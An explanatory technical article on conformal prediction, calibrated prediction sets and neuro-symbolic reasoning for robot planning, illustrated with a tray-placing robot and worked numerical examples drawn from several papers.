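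*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström et al., 2025) treats a set with both answers as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. This makes sense when the score is the distance to the nearest example with the same label, one of the scores used in the paper. A photo unlike any example is far from both the clear and the blocked bays, so the set excludes both answers. If the score is instead one minus the VLM's probability for an answer, an empty set shows only that the VLM was less decisive than it usually is when it is right. The photo may be novel or just ambiguous, so a robot that responds differently to the two cases needs a score that separates them.

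### Ten predicates at once

A longer plan might depend on ten predicates. If each has 90% coverage and their misses never coincide, the joint coverage is zero. The Bonferroni correction prevents this. The chance that at least one of ten sets misses can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, so developers who want 90% joint coverage can set α to 0.10/10 = 0.01 for each predicate:

P(at least one miss) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

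This holds no matter how the errors depend on one another, but it requires more data and produces larger sets. Each predicate now needs at least 99 examples, although the same 99 photos can serve all ten predicates if someone labels every predicate in every photo. With exactly 99, the threshold is the largest score, so one odd photo or labelling mistake can determine it. In the example with 19 bays, the largest score was 0.85. At that threshold, the set contains both answers whenever the VLM's probability of "clear" is between 0.15 and 0.85.

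Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. As the number of predicates grows, the error allowed for each one approaches zero and the sets get larger. However, if the errors are independent, Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary. Each predicate could then have an α of about 0.0105 instead of 0.01, which reduces the minimum from 99 examples to 95. Bonferroni is much stricter than necessary only when the errors tend to occur together.

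Developers can avoid splitting α by giving each scene a single score, the largest of the scores for the correct answers to its ten predicates. If a new scene's score is below the threshold, all ten correct answers are in their sets, so one threshold at α = 0.1 gives 90% joint coverage. Nine scenes are enough for a finite threshold, but the predicate that the VLM handles worst sets the threshold for all the others. Every scene also needs a full set of labels, which Bortolotti and colleagues say are seldom available.

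In a simulated navigation task by Lindemann and colleagues, a robot must pass within 0.6 distance units of two places that it knows only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. If the calibrated threshold for this score is C, the planner aims to pass within 0.6 − C of each measured position, so that the robot still comes close enough when the sensors are off by as much as C. For a target of 95%, the measured coverage of the sensor errors over 500 repetitions was 96.3% with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

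A single score per scene could also give Azran and Keren's belief sets a guarantee, which they leave to future work. For each labelled scene, the score would be the total probability of all states at least as likely as the true one. The conformal threshold for these scores would then replace the total chosen by the user. The guarantee would hold even if the individual probabilities were wrong, as long as new scenes resembled the labelled ones.

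### How often a single answer is wrong

The robot can act only when a set is a singleton, meaning it contains just one answer. Suppose that 60% of the sets for clear(bay) are singletons and the other 40% contain both answers. A set with both answers always includes the correct one, so all the misses are in the singletons. If the overall miss rate is 10%, the error rate among singletons, where the robot appears to be sure, is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%.

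Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula:

error rate of singletons = (α − share of empty sets)/share of singletons.

It is exact when conformal prediction breaks ties at random and receives the correct answer after each case, and approximate when there is one fixed calibration set. For the random scores above, about 18% of the sets are singletons and 1% are empty. The error rate among singletons is therefore (0.10 − 0.01)/0.18 = 50%, no better than a coin flip, even though coverage is exactly at the guaranteed level.

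The formula also implies that if there are no empty sets and the miss rate is exactly α, the error rate among singletons is at least α, and equals α only when every set is a singleton. A score that produces more singletons at the same coverage therefore lowers their error rate. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) designs scores for this purpose, balancing the number of singletons against average set size.

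Developers can estimate the error rate among singletons without further labels by counting empty sets and singletons. If 1,000 new photos give 20 empty sets and 600 singletons at α = 0.1, about 100 sets should miss the true label. The 20 empty sets all miss, so about 80 of the 600 singletons should be wrong, or about 13%. Reducing α lowers the error rate but usually leaves fewer singletons. In one test by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, on data about chemicals, no choice of α made more than about 40% of the sets singletons.

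A robot can also select cases in other ways, for example by comparing several bays and driving to the one with the highest probability of being clear. A guarantee of 90% coverage over all bays does not guarantee 90% coverage among the chosen ones. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) presents a method intended to give coverage among the selected cases, even when the selection rule depends on the data.

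### Coverage for whom?

The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning it averages over new cases and over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. They have only one calibration set, and its threshold may be too low. According to Lindemann and colleagues, a threshold's actual coverage follows a beta distribution if the scores vary continuously. For 19 examples and α = 0.1, this implies a 42% chance that coverage is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 examples.

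Developers who want a guarantee for the specific threshold they computed need a calibration-conditional one, such as 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. The simplest way to get this is to set the threshold to the largest of 29 independent calibration scores. Coverage is then below 90% only if all 29 scores are among the lowest 90% of possible scores, which has probability 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%. The marginal guarantee needs only nine examples for 90% coverage. For 99% coverage, the calibration-conditional guarantee needs at least 299 examples, compared with 99 for the marginal guarantee.

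Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, develop a guarantee of this kind for models that replace slow engineering simulations. They want to know the models' error in each region of an aircraft, but some regions have very few data points. Robot developers face the same shortage if they want a separate threshold for each site or lighting condition.

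A program can have high marginal coverage and still fail on every case of one type. If 95 bays in 100 are clear, a program that always returns {true} has 95% coverage but is wrong about every blocked bay. Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each group, so the coverage guarantee holds within each group. For clear(bay), the groups could be clear bays and blocked bays. The software would use a threshold computed from clear bays to decide whether to include "true" in the set, and one computed from blocked bays to decide whether to include "false". With a 90% coverage target, at most 10% of blocked bays would then get a set without "false", on average over calibration sets.

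That still doesn't determine how often {true} is wrong. Suppose 60% of clear bays and 10% of blocked bays get {true}. If one bay in ten is blocked, 54% of all bays are clear and get {true}, and 1% are blocked and get {true}, so {true} is wrong 1.8% of the time. If half the bays are blocked, {true} is wrong 14% of the time with the same thresholds. The robot's developers therefore need to know how common blocked bays are, and they can't learn this from the calibration data if they collected the two groups separately.

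Each group needs at least nine examples for a 90% guarantee, and many more for a stable threshold. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

### Learning the score

A fixed score often adds the same safety margin in easy and hard situations. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to adapt the margin to the situation. For navigation, the network receives 20 features of each point on a planned path, such as the width of the passage and the density of obstacles. It outputs a margin for that point, and calibration on separate data then adds an offset.

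The tests used five simulated environments, with 1,250 trials per method. The simulated laser scanner missed some glass, other obstacles were partly hidden, and the robot's position estimate drifted. On average, the robot succeeded in 78% of trials without a margin, 88% with a fixed conformal margin and 92% with the learned one. In the shopping mall, the fixed margin lengthened paths by 9.2% and the learned margin by 3.9%. The learned margin was narrower in open passages and wider at doorways and corners.

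The method also shrank the margins around objects in camera images by about half, but coverage on a standard set of everyday photographs was higher for small objects (94.2%) than for large ones (84.7%). Kumar and colleagues chose this imbalance by setting a training target of only 85% for large objects. A robot that must avoid a large vehicle may need higher coverage for large objects than for small ones.

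In image classification, some of the reduction in set size came from lower coverage. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, the average set shrank from 1.73 labels to 1.56 while coverage fell from 89.6% to 88.0%. Coverage was below the 90% target on all five classification datasets, possibly because Kumar and colleagues replace the usual threshold with a weighted average of five neighbouring scores, three of which rank below it. The rank argument applies to the exact score at the required position, and a lower threshold can exclude the correct label more often, although they state that their method preserves the guarantee. A learned score keeps the guarantee only if developers fix it before calibration and then use the standard threshold.

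### Positions and contacts together

A moving object's state often has both continuous and discrete parts. A tray has a position, but it may also be sliding freely, touching the bay's side panel or wedged in a corner. A planner could represent these contact modes as predicates. The contact mode also affects the uncertainty about the tray's position, because a tray against a panel can't move further towards it.

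In *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, Marques, Popov and Berenson (2026) calibrate forecasts of such mixed states. An approximate motion model generates a cloud of possible next positions, called particles. The score measures how far the true next position is from the cloud. In their first task, it is the distance to the eighth-nearest of 16 particles. A decision tree groups the calibration examples by current state, action and next contact mode, and each group gets its own threshold. They fit the tree on 70% of the data and compute the thresholds on the rest, so that the choice of groups doesn't affect the guarantee.

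The robot doesn't know which contact mode comes next, so the software builds a region of possible positions for each mode, using that mode's own threshold, and combines the regions. It leaves out positions inside walls, which are physically impossible.

The first task was a simulated labyrinth toy, in which a controller tilts a board to steer a marble around pits. The marble moved differently from the motion model's predictions. With a 90% target, Marques and colleagues compared their method with an earlier particle-based method that has one threshold for all cases:

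| Where the marble ends up | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| Free space | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| Along a wall | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| In a corner | 99.0% | 90.6% |

Both methods met the overall target, but the single threshold missed nearly a quarter of the free-space cases, in which no wall limits the marble's motion. When Marques and colleagues grouped the examples only by state and action, free-space coverage was still only 83.7%, so the contact mode is also needed. Group thresholds made the regions about 40% larger than a single threshold did.

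Across six sections of the maze, with 30 runs each, the marble reached its goal in 91% of runs with the new method, 71% with the single threshold and 73% with uncalibrated particles. In a second simulation, a robot arm had to insert an 8 mm peg into a 9 mm hole from 50 starting positions. It succeeded in 78% of runs with the new method, 48% with the best alternatives and 14% without calibration.

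Regions with correct coverage weren't always useful for planning. A variant that used the distance to the nearest particle also covered about 90% of cases in every contact mode, but it inserted the peg in only 20% of runs. In one section of the maze, it ran out of time in 93% of runs. Marques and colleagues found that its more irregular regions were harder for the planner to use.

The guarantee also covers only the first predicted step. Later predictions start from earlier ones instead of observed states, so they are not exchangeable with the calibration examples. Even for the first step, the method assumes the robot knows its current state exactly and has a correct map of the walls. Each section of the maze needed between 124,000 and 165,000 calibration examples, which are easy to generate in a simulator but would take a real robot a long time to collect.

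## How does uncertainty pass through logical rules?

A planner combines predicates in rules, such as "it is safe to place the tray if the robot is in the bay and the bay is clear", and acts on the conclusion. It can carry uncertainty about the predicates through to the conclusion as either a probability or a prediction set. Calculating the probability requires knowing how the predicates' errors depend on one another. Using prediction sets avoids this requirement but often leaves the conclusion "unknown".

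### One rule, two routes

Suppose the calibrated probabilities of in(robot,bay) and clear(bay) are 0.945 and 0.90. The probability of "safe" depends on how often the two predicates are false together. It is 0.845 if they are never false together, 0.945 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85 if they are independent, and 0.90 if the robot is outside only when the bay is also blocked. The range is narrow because both probabilities are high. For two predicates at 0.60, it runs from 0.20 to 0.60.

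Suppose conformal prediction returns {true} for in(robot,bay) and {true, false} for clear(bay). The rule gives "safe" if the bay is clear and "unsafe" if it is blocked, so the set for the conclusion contains both answers, which means "unknown". If the set for clear(bay) were {false}, the conclusion would be "unsafe" wherever the robot was.

If the rule is correct and both input sets contain the right answer, the conclusion's set does too. Two sets with 95% coverage each therefore give a conclusion with at least 90% coverage, no matter how their errors are related. But the sets discard information that a planner could use. Bays with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 may both come out as "unknown", whereas a planner that had the probabilities would favour the first.

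Some neuro-symbolic systems use fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree and computes "and" with a fixed formula. Three common formulas take the product of the two values, the smaller value, or their sum minus one. For the tray, they give 0.85, 0.90 and 0.845, which are the probabilities when errors in the two predicates are independent, overlap completely or don't overlap. A fixed formula can give the wrong value when a rule mentions the same predicate twice. For example, the product formula gives "clear and clear" a value of 0.81, although it means the same as "clear", which has a value of 0.90.

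### Adding up possible worlds

*DeepProbLog* (2018) introduced a programming language that avoids this mistake. It extends ProbLog, an older language in which a programmer gives each basic fact a probability and then writes ordinary logical rules. Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world. A world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its facts having those values, and a conclusion's probability is the total for all worlds in which the rules make it true. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this total as a weighted model count, because "model" is the logician's word for a world that satisfies a formula. The tray rule has four worlds:

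| World | Probability | Safe to place? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in bay, bay clear | 0.945 × 0.90 = 0.8505 | yes |
| Robot in bay, bay blocked | 0.945 × 0.10 = 0.0945 | no |
| Robot outside, bay clear | 0.055 × 0.90 = 0.0495 | no |
| Robot outside, bay blocked | 0.055 × 0.10 = 0.0055 | no |

Suppose another rule lets the gripper open if it is safe to place the tray and the bay is clear. The second condition is redundant because the first already includes it. A program that multiplies probabilities at each rule gets 0.8505 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77. The weighted model count stays at 0.85 because clear(bay) has a single value in each world, however many rules use it.

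The same principle applies when different conclusions share a cause. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm. Mary phones if the alarm sounds and she hears it (0.5), and John phones if it sounds and he hears it (0.4). The alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so Mary phones with probability 0.14 and John with 0.112. Both calls depend on the same alarm, so the weighted model count for both phoning is 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056. Multiplying 0.14 by 0.112 would treat the calls as independent and give only about 0.016.

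This accounts only for dependence that the programmer has written into the program. ProbLog treats the basic facts as independent, so it counts ten camera frames of one bay as ten independent pieces of evidence unless the programmer adds a fact such as "the panel hides a crate" and makes the frames depend on it. The number of worlds also doubles with every fact. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses intermediate results, but some sets of rules have no small circuit.

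DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network that takes an image as input. The conclusion's probability then varies smoothly with the network's outputs, so training can adjust the network using only labels for the conclusions. Manhaeve and colleagues train it on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. For a pair labelled 8, training raises the probability of digit pairs that add up to 8, such as 3 and 5. The resulting digit network also works for sums of longer numbers without further training. Robot developers could save a great deal of labelling by recording whether each placement was safe instead of checking every predicate in every image.

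### Right answers from wrong predicates

A network trained only on a rule's conclusions can learn the wrong predicates. Suppose developers train one network on the tray rule, using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Swapping in(robot,bay) and clear(bay) doesn't change the rule, so the network may learn each predicate as the other and still get every label right. This can cause errors when another rule uses only one of them. For example, the action enter requires only clear(bay), but if the network has swapped the predicates, its output for clear(bay) indicates whether the robot is already in the bay.

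This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a way of assigning predicates that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true predicates. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between the two conditions for the tray.

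Gaps in the training data create further shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd, a test from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), uses images of handwritten digits but includes only eight sums. The four with even digits are 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7 gets all four right, since 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. The eight sums are consistent with six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, so there are 36 ways to read the ten digits, of which one is correct. Given the new pair 2 and 4, this network would answer 8 instead of 6.

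More examples of the same eight sums wouldn't help. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that labels for the conclusions aren't generally enough to identify the correct predicates. The problem isn't specific to DeepProbLog either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* points out that softening the rules, as fuzzy systems do, usually leaves the shortcuts as equally good solutions.

Shortcuts make confidence misleading because training does not penalise confidence in a wrong predicate that leads to the right label. Bortolotti and colleagues report an extreme case, in which a DeepProbLog model had to tell whether the sum of two digits was even. It was right 99% of the time, but it identified both digits correctly in only 3% of cases. Calibrating such a model on its conclusions would make it look excellent. Developers can find the error only by checking the predicates against labelled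 examples.

One remedy is to label predicates during training. Another is to train several networks and treat a predicate as doubtful where they disagree, which works if they happen to learn different shortcuts. A ready-made VLM is probably less prone to shortcuts, because it learned what "clear" means from human descriptions. The risk returns if developers train it further on task outcomes, or if a robot invents its own predicates from recorded successes and failures.

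### Prediction sets inside a program

A robot's rules may also be programs that count objects, filter lists or compare distances. *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) combines prediction sets for such programs with abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. Each step must return a description that includes every result it could produce from the values it received, so the output set contains the true output if the input sets contain the true values.

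*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a handwritten ledger. A neural network reads the digits, and a program counts the amounts above 5 dollars. For four entries, conformal prediction returns the sets of possible digits {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The first entry doesn't count, the last two do, and the second counts only if it is an 8, so the output is {2, 3}. The uncertainty about the third entry doesn't affect the output because 6 and 9 are both above 5.

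The exact method runs the program on every combination of possible readings, here 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. Five images with four possible readings each would need 1,024 runs. Abstract interpretation can replace {0, 8} with the interval from 0 to 8 and run the program once, but this loses precision. The program would have to return "unknown" for whether the second digit is a 4, although 4 was never in the prediction set. A simple step-by-step pass can also miss that repeated occurrences of a predicate have the same truth value. If clear(bay) is unknown, the pass may return "unknown" for "the bay is clear or not clear", which is always true.

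Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this loss by adding further conformal steps at intermediate points when they know the whole program in advance. For the tray, besides deriving a set for "safe" from the predicates, developers could calibrate one directly on labelled examples of safe and unsafe placements. In tests on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, the method met its coverage guarantee with sets of reasonable size.

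Barnaby and colleagues also reason backwards. Suppose a user confirms that exactly two of the ledger's digits are below 4. The 3 is one of them, and the last two entries can't be below 4, so the second entry must be 0. Here the backward step uses new information from the user's answer.

Rules can also remove impossible combinations. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) builds a prediction set of whole states and deletes those that break a known rule. For example, it would delete a state in which the gripper holds a tray that is standing in the bay, if a rule forbids this. If every true state obeys the rules, the true state is never deleted, so coverage stays the same. But if the gripper is still touching a tray in the bay and a detector counts this as holding, the rule deletes the true state.

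### Revising predicates and conclusions together

Calibrating "safe" separately from the predicates can lead to contradictions. The conclusion's set may be {safe} while the predicates' sets still allow a blocked bay. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, the fullest version of Ramalingam and colleagues' method keeps only conclusions that are in both the directly calibrated set and the set derived from the predicates, but it leaves the predicates' sets unchanged. Bortolotti and colleagues' own method, COCOCO (conformality, consistency and conciseness), revises both the predicates' sets and the conclusion's set.

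COCOCO calls the predicates "concepts" and the conclusion a "label". It starts with a concept set, which lists the possible combinations of predicate values and misses the true one with probability at most β. By default, it builds this set by computing a conformal set for each predicate, with a Bonferroni correction, and taking all combinations of the values in those sets. It calibrates the conclusion separately to get a label set, which misses the true label with probability at most α.

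Deduction applies the rule to each combination in the concept set and collects the resulting labels. Abduction collects every combination that would produce a label in the label set. The revision then keeps only the labels in the label set that deduction also found and the combinations in the concept set that abduction also found.

For example, suppose the concept set allows a 7 followed by a 5 or a 6, and the label set for their sum is {12, 14}. Deduction gives the possible sums 12 and 13, which rules out 14. Abduction rules out the pair (7, 6), because its sum is neither 12 nor 14. This leaves the pair (7, 5) and the sum 12.

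One revision is enough, because a second would remove nothing. Each combination that remains produces a label from the original label set, and that label also remains because it can be deduced from the combination. Likewise, each remaining label can be deduced from at least one remaining combination. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the result is the largest pair of consistent sets within the original two.

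In the tray example, the method can also remove doubt without new evidence. Suppose calibration keeps predicate values with a probability of at least 0.08 and labels with a probability of at least 0.20. With the earlier probabilities, the sets are {true} for in(robot,bay), {true, false} for clear(bay) and {safe} for the label, because "unsafe" has a probability of only about 0.15. Abduction from "safe" leaves one combination, in which the bay is clear. This removes the doubt about clear(bay), although the robot has taken no further picture and the label's probability came from the same two predicates. If the bay is actually blocked, the revision has removed the true state from the concept set.

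The coverage guarantee reflects this. The true combination survives if it was in the concept set and the true label was in the label set. The first condition fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, so

coverage after revision ≥ 1 − α − β.

The same bound holds for the labels. With α = β = 0.1, the guarantee is 80%. The actual coverage can be higher because the bound counts a case twice when both sets fail. Developers who need a 90% guarantee after the revision could set both error rates to 0.05, but this makes both starting sets larger.

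The bound assumes that the rules are sound, which here means that the true predicate values always lead to the true label.

### What the tests found

Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on eight image and text datasets, none of which involved a robot. They used a fifth of each test set for calibration and the rest for evaluation, set α = β = 0.1, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The table compares COCOCO with the version of Ramalingam and colleagues' method that revises only the labels, on four datasets, using models built with DeepProbLog. Set size is the average number of combinations.

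| Dataset | Possible combinations | Size (coverage), labels revised | Size (coverage), COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.30 (0.91) | 2.90 (0.83) |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 (0.90) | 53.49 (0.83) |
| RIVAL-10 photos | 128 | 6.33 (0.92) | 5.85 (0.84) |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 100 | 100 (1.00) | 12.13 (0.90) |

In the X-ray test, the concepts are four findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung, each present or absent. The label is a severity level equal to the number of findings present, a rule that Bortolotti and colleagues made up for the test. Both methods gave the same label sets, which contained 1.60 levels on average and had a coverage of 0.88. On average, 55% of the combinations in a concept set matched a level in the label set with the earlier method, compared with 100% with COCOCO.

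Every reduction in set size came with lower coverage, because some of the combinations COCOCO removed were the true one. For the X-rays, it removed 2.4 combinations per image, and coverage fell by 8 percentage points. The rule mostly removed wrong combinations, since only about 3% of those removed were the true one, compared with 17% of all combinations in the original sets. For the RIVAL-10 photos, COCOCO removed only about 0.5 combinations per image, and coverage again fell by 8 points. Roughly one in six of the removed combinations was the true one, about the same share as in the original sets, so the rule was no better than random choice at picking out wrong combinations.

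The largest reduction in set size, on MNIST-EvenOdd, is mostly due to the poor starting point. The model had learned its digits from sums alone and identified both correctly in 13% of cases, so when it was calibrated on labelled digits, a set had to include all 100 digit pairs to reach the required coverage. COCOCO then made the sets consistent by keeping only the pairs that matched a sum in the label set, but it can't repair a reasoning shortcut. The sums 6, 10 and 12 have seven, nine and seven such pairs, and the label sets contained 1.55 sums on average, which explains the final size of about 12 pairs. Abduction from the sums alone gave exactly the same result.

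The benefit also depends on the initial label set excluding some labels. When Bortolotti and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with Logic Tensor Networks, a fuzzy-logic system, the initial label sets contained all five severity levels, so abduction ruled out almost nothing. The average concept set shrank only from 6.58 combinations to 6.56.

A variant lets users choose the set sizes and then reports the coverage. It replaces the conformal threshold with e-values, which are scores that average at most 1 for the correct answer. The correct answer's score therefore reaches 1/β with probability at most β, so the method excludes any combination that scores that high. For the X-rays, Bortolotti and colleagues limited the average set sizes to two labels and five combinations. The resulting sets averaged 1.80 labels and 3.57 combinations, with coverages of 0.91 and 0.89. The method chose error rates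 that averaged 0.18 for labels and 0.23 for concepts, so the proved bound on coverage after the revision is only 1 − 0.18 − 0.23 = 0.59.

E-values also need no Bonferroni correction, because the average of several e-values is itself an e-value. The benefit is limited, however, because low scores dilute a high one in the average. If nine of ten predicate values in a combination look right and one looks wrong, then with β = 0.1 the score of the one that looks wrong must reach about 100 instead of 10 to exclude the combination.

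### When the rules are incomplete

The rules for RIVAL-10 are incomplete on purpose. They identify ten kinds of animals and vehicles from seven attributes, such as wheels, wings and horns. Cars and trucks have the same attributes, and so do dogs and horses. Even with perfect attributes, a program that must choose one class is right only half the time for these four classes, or 80% of the time overall if all ten are equally common. Writing δ for the probability that deduction finds the true label when the concept set contains the true combination, the bound for labels becomes

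(1 − β) × δ − α = 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

The revised label sets had a much higher reported coverage, 0.89, but this is hard to reconcile with the 0.74 coverage of deduction alone. The revised sets contain only labels that deduction found, so they can't include the true label more often. The evaluation may have kept both "car" and "truck" when measuring one coverage and picked one of them when measuring the other. Until someone explains the difference, the 0.89 is weak evidence that the method tolerates incomplete rules.

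The tray rule is also incomplete if the bay floor slopes. Suppose the tray slides away in 5% of cases where the robot is in the bay and the bay is clear. Then δ = 0.95, and the bound for "safe" falls from 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.755. Developers have to estimate δ from actual placements.

### From classification tests to a robot

The number of combinations can grow too quickly for COCOCO to list them all. Only predicates whose sets contain both values increase it, and each one doubles it, so three give 8 combinations and twenty give more than a million. The Bonferroni correction makes this worse because it leaves both values in more of the sets. In the tests, COCOCO took at most 1.5 times as long as the unmodified systems, but Bortolotti and colleagues expect listing combinations to become a bottleneck with very many concepts, as in a dataset of driving scenes.

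To save computation, a program can apply the rule to each combination in the concept set and drop those whose label is not in the label set. This gives the same result as abduction without listing everything abduction would find, which may include many improbable combinations. Calibrating whole states instead of separate predicates can also make the concept set smaller. Ledaguenel and colleagues keep every state whose probability exceeds a threshold t. Because the probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/t states can qualify, or 25 for a threshold of 0.04. With an inaccurate model, however, calibration may lower the threshold to 0.0001, which allows up to 10,000 states.

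A robot also needs true labels for "safe", and their source determines what the guarantee covers. If developers check the predicates by hand and apply the rule to them, the rule is sound by construction, as it was for the X-rays. But the guarantee then covers only the rule's output, so "safe" still counts as correct when the tray slides off a sloping floor. If developers instead record what happened in real placements, the guarantee covers the outcome. Each label then requires a real placement, and the unsafe examples come from placements that went wrong.

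## How can a planner work with several possible states?

A robot that isn't sure whether the bay is clear still has to choose its next action. With hard grounding, the planner uses only the most likely state. A planner can instead weigh every possible state, every outcome of each action and everything the robot might see later. A compromise is to look for one plan that works from several likely states, which takes much less computation than weighing every possibility.

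The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a set of states s, actions a and observations o. It also specifies the probability T(s′ | s, a) that an action leads from state s to state s′, the probability O(o | s′, a) of then observing o, and a cost for each action in each state. The robot never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b and updates it after every action and observation:

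b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

The program then rescales the values so they add up to 1. A solution is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each belief to minimize the expected total cost.

Suppose the bay is clear with probability 0.60. Hitting a crate costs 100, driving to a distant free bay costs 20, and a second look, which is right nine times in ten, costs 3. Entering at once has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the robot looks first, it sees "blocked" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42 and drives to the distant bay. With probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, it wrongly sees "clear" and hits the crate. Looking first therefore has an expected cost of 3 + 0.42 × 20 + 0.04 × 100 = 15.4. This is lower than the 40 for entering at once or the 20 for driving straight to the distant bay, so a POMDP planner chooses to look first without needing a separate rule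 about when to look.

The drawback is size. With thirty predicates, a belief consists of more than a billion numbers, and the policy must cover every belief that could arise. Azran and Keren call planning over full beliefs generally intractable for such problems. Cheaper methods give the planner less information:

| Approach | What the planner receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hard grounding | One state | A sequence of actions |
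| Conformant planning | A belief set | One sequence that works from every state in the set |
| Conformant probabilistic planning | A belief and a required probability θ | One sequence that reaches the goal with probability at least θ |
| POMDP | A belief, costs, and probabilities of outcomes and observations | A policy that reacts to what the robot sees |

### One plan for two states

Suppose the robot is outside the bay with the tray, and the bay is either clear (probability 0.60) or contains a crate (0.40). The plan "enter, set-down" works only from the first state, because enter requires a clear bay. Now suppose the robot also has a hook and a drag-out action, which pulls any crate out of the bay and changes nothing if there is none.

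| Action | If the bay is clear | If it contains a crate |
|---|---|---|
| drag-out | Nothing changes | The bay becomes clear |
| enter | The robot is in the bay | The robot is in the bay |
| set-down | The tray is in the bay | The tray is in the bay |

This is a conformant plan. Drag-out leads to the same state from either starting possibility, so the robot never needs to find out which one was true. The first action is unnecessary in six cases out of ten.

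Conformant probabilistic planning lets the planner ignore some of the risk, as long as the plan succeeds with a probability of at least θ. At θ = 0.6, "enter, set-down" is good enough. At θ = 0.9, the plan must also work when there is a crate. Ran Taig and Ronen Brafman showed in 2013 that a planner can solve this problem by choosing a set of possible states with a total probability of at least θ and finding a conformant plan, which works from every state in that set.

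The choice of states can determine whether the planner finds a plan. Suppose three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and θ is 0.7. The first state reaches θ when paired with either of the others. If a conformant plan exists only for the first and third, a planner that always takes the most likely states will miss it. Sometimes no set that reaches θ has a plan. Without the hook, for example, the robot can't reach θ = 0.9 and has to look again, ask a person or accept a lower θ.

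### Planning with a VLM's doubts

Azran and colleagues apply this idea to VLMs in a system called Robust Vision-Language Planning (RoVLaP). It combines the VLM's answers over time with the log-odds update and excludes states that break the rules of the task. The Fast Downward planner can find many of these rules automatically by analysing the PDDL files. RoVLaP then collects the most likely remaining states until their total probability reaches θ, and passes this set to a conformant planner.

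If no plan exists for the set, the program searches for the largest θ for which one does. A user who asks for 0.9 may therefore get a plan that covers much less. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers would need to add a minimum θ below which the robot doesn't act.

In one household task, a bowl may be inside a closed cabinet, so RoVLaP's plan opens the cabinet before driving to the bowl. This plan works wherever the bowl is. In another task, a book near the gripper looks as if the robot is holding it. RoVLaP first tries to place the book on the shelf, then fetches it and places it again. If the gripper is empty, the first attempt has no effect in the simulator, but a real action can do harm when the robot is wrong about the state.

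A VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, so a robot that replans at every mismatch may never get anything done. RoVLaP replans in three situations:

- **Improbable plan:** the program carries the belief set forward through the actions taken so far, and its probability has dropped below θ.
- **Unsafe action:** the preconditions of the next action don't hold in every state of the set.
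- **Plan exhaustion:** the plan has ended, but the probability that the goal holds is still below θ.

Azran and colleagues compared RoVLaP with hard grounding on ViPlan's household tasks, using GPT-4.1 for both and no information about hidden objects:

| Tasks | Success, hard grounding | Success, RoVLaP | Valid first plan, hard grounding | Valid first plan, RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
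| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Hard | 0% | 66.7% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

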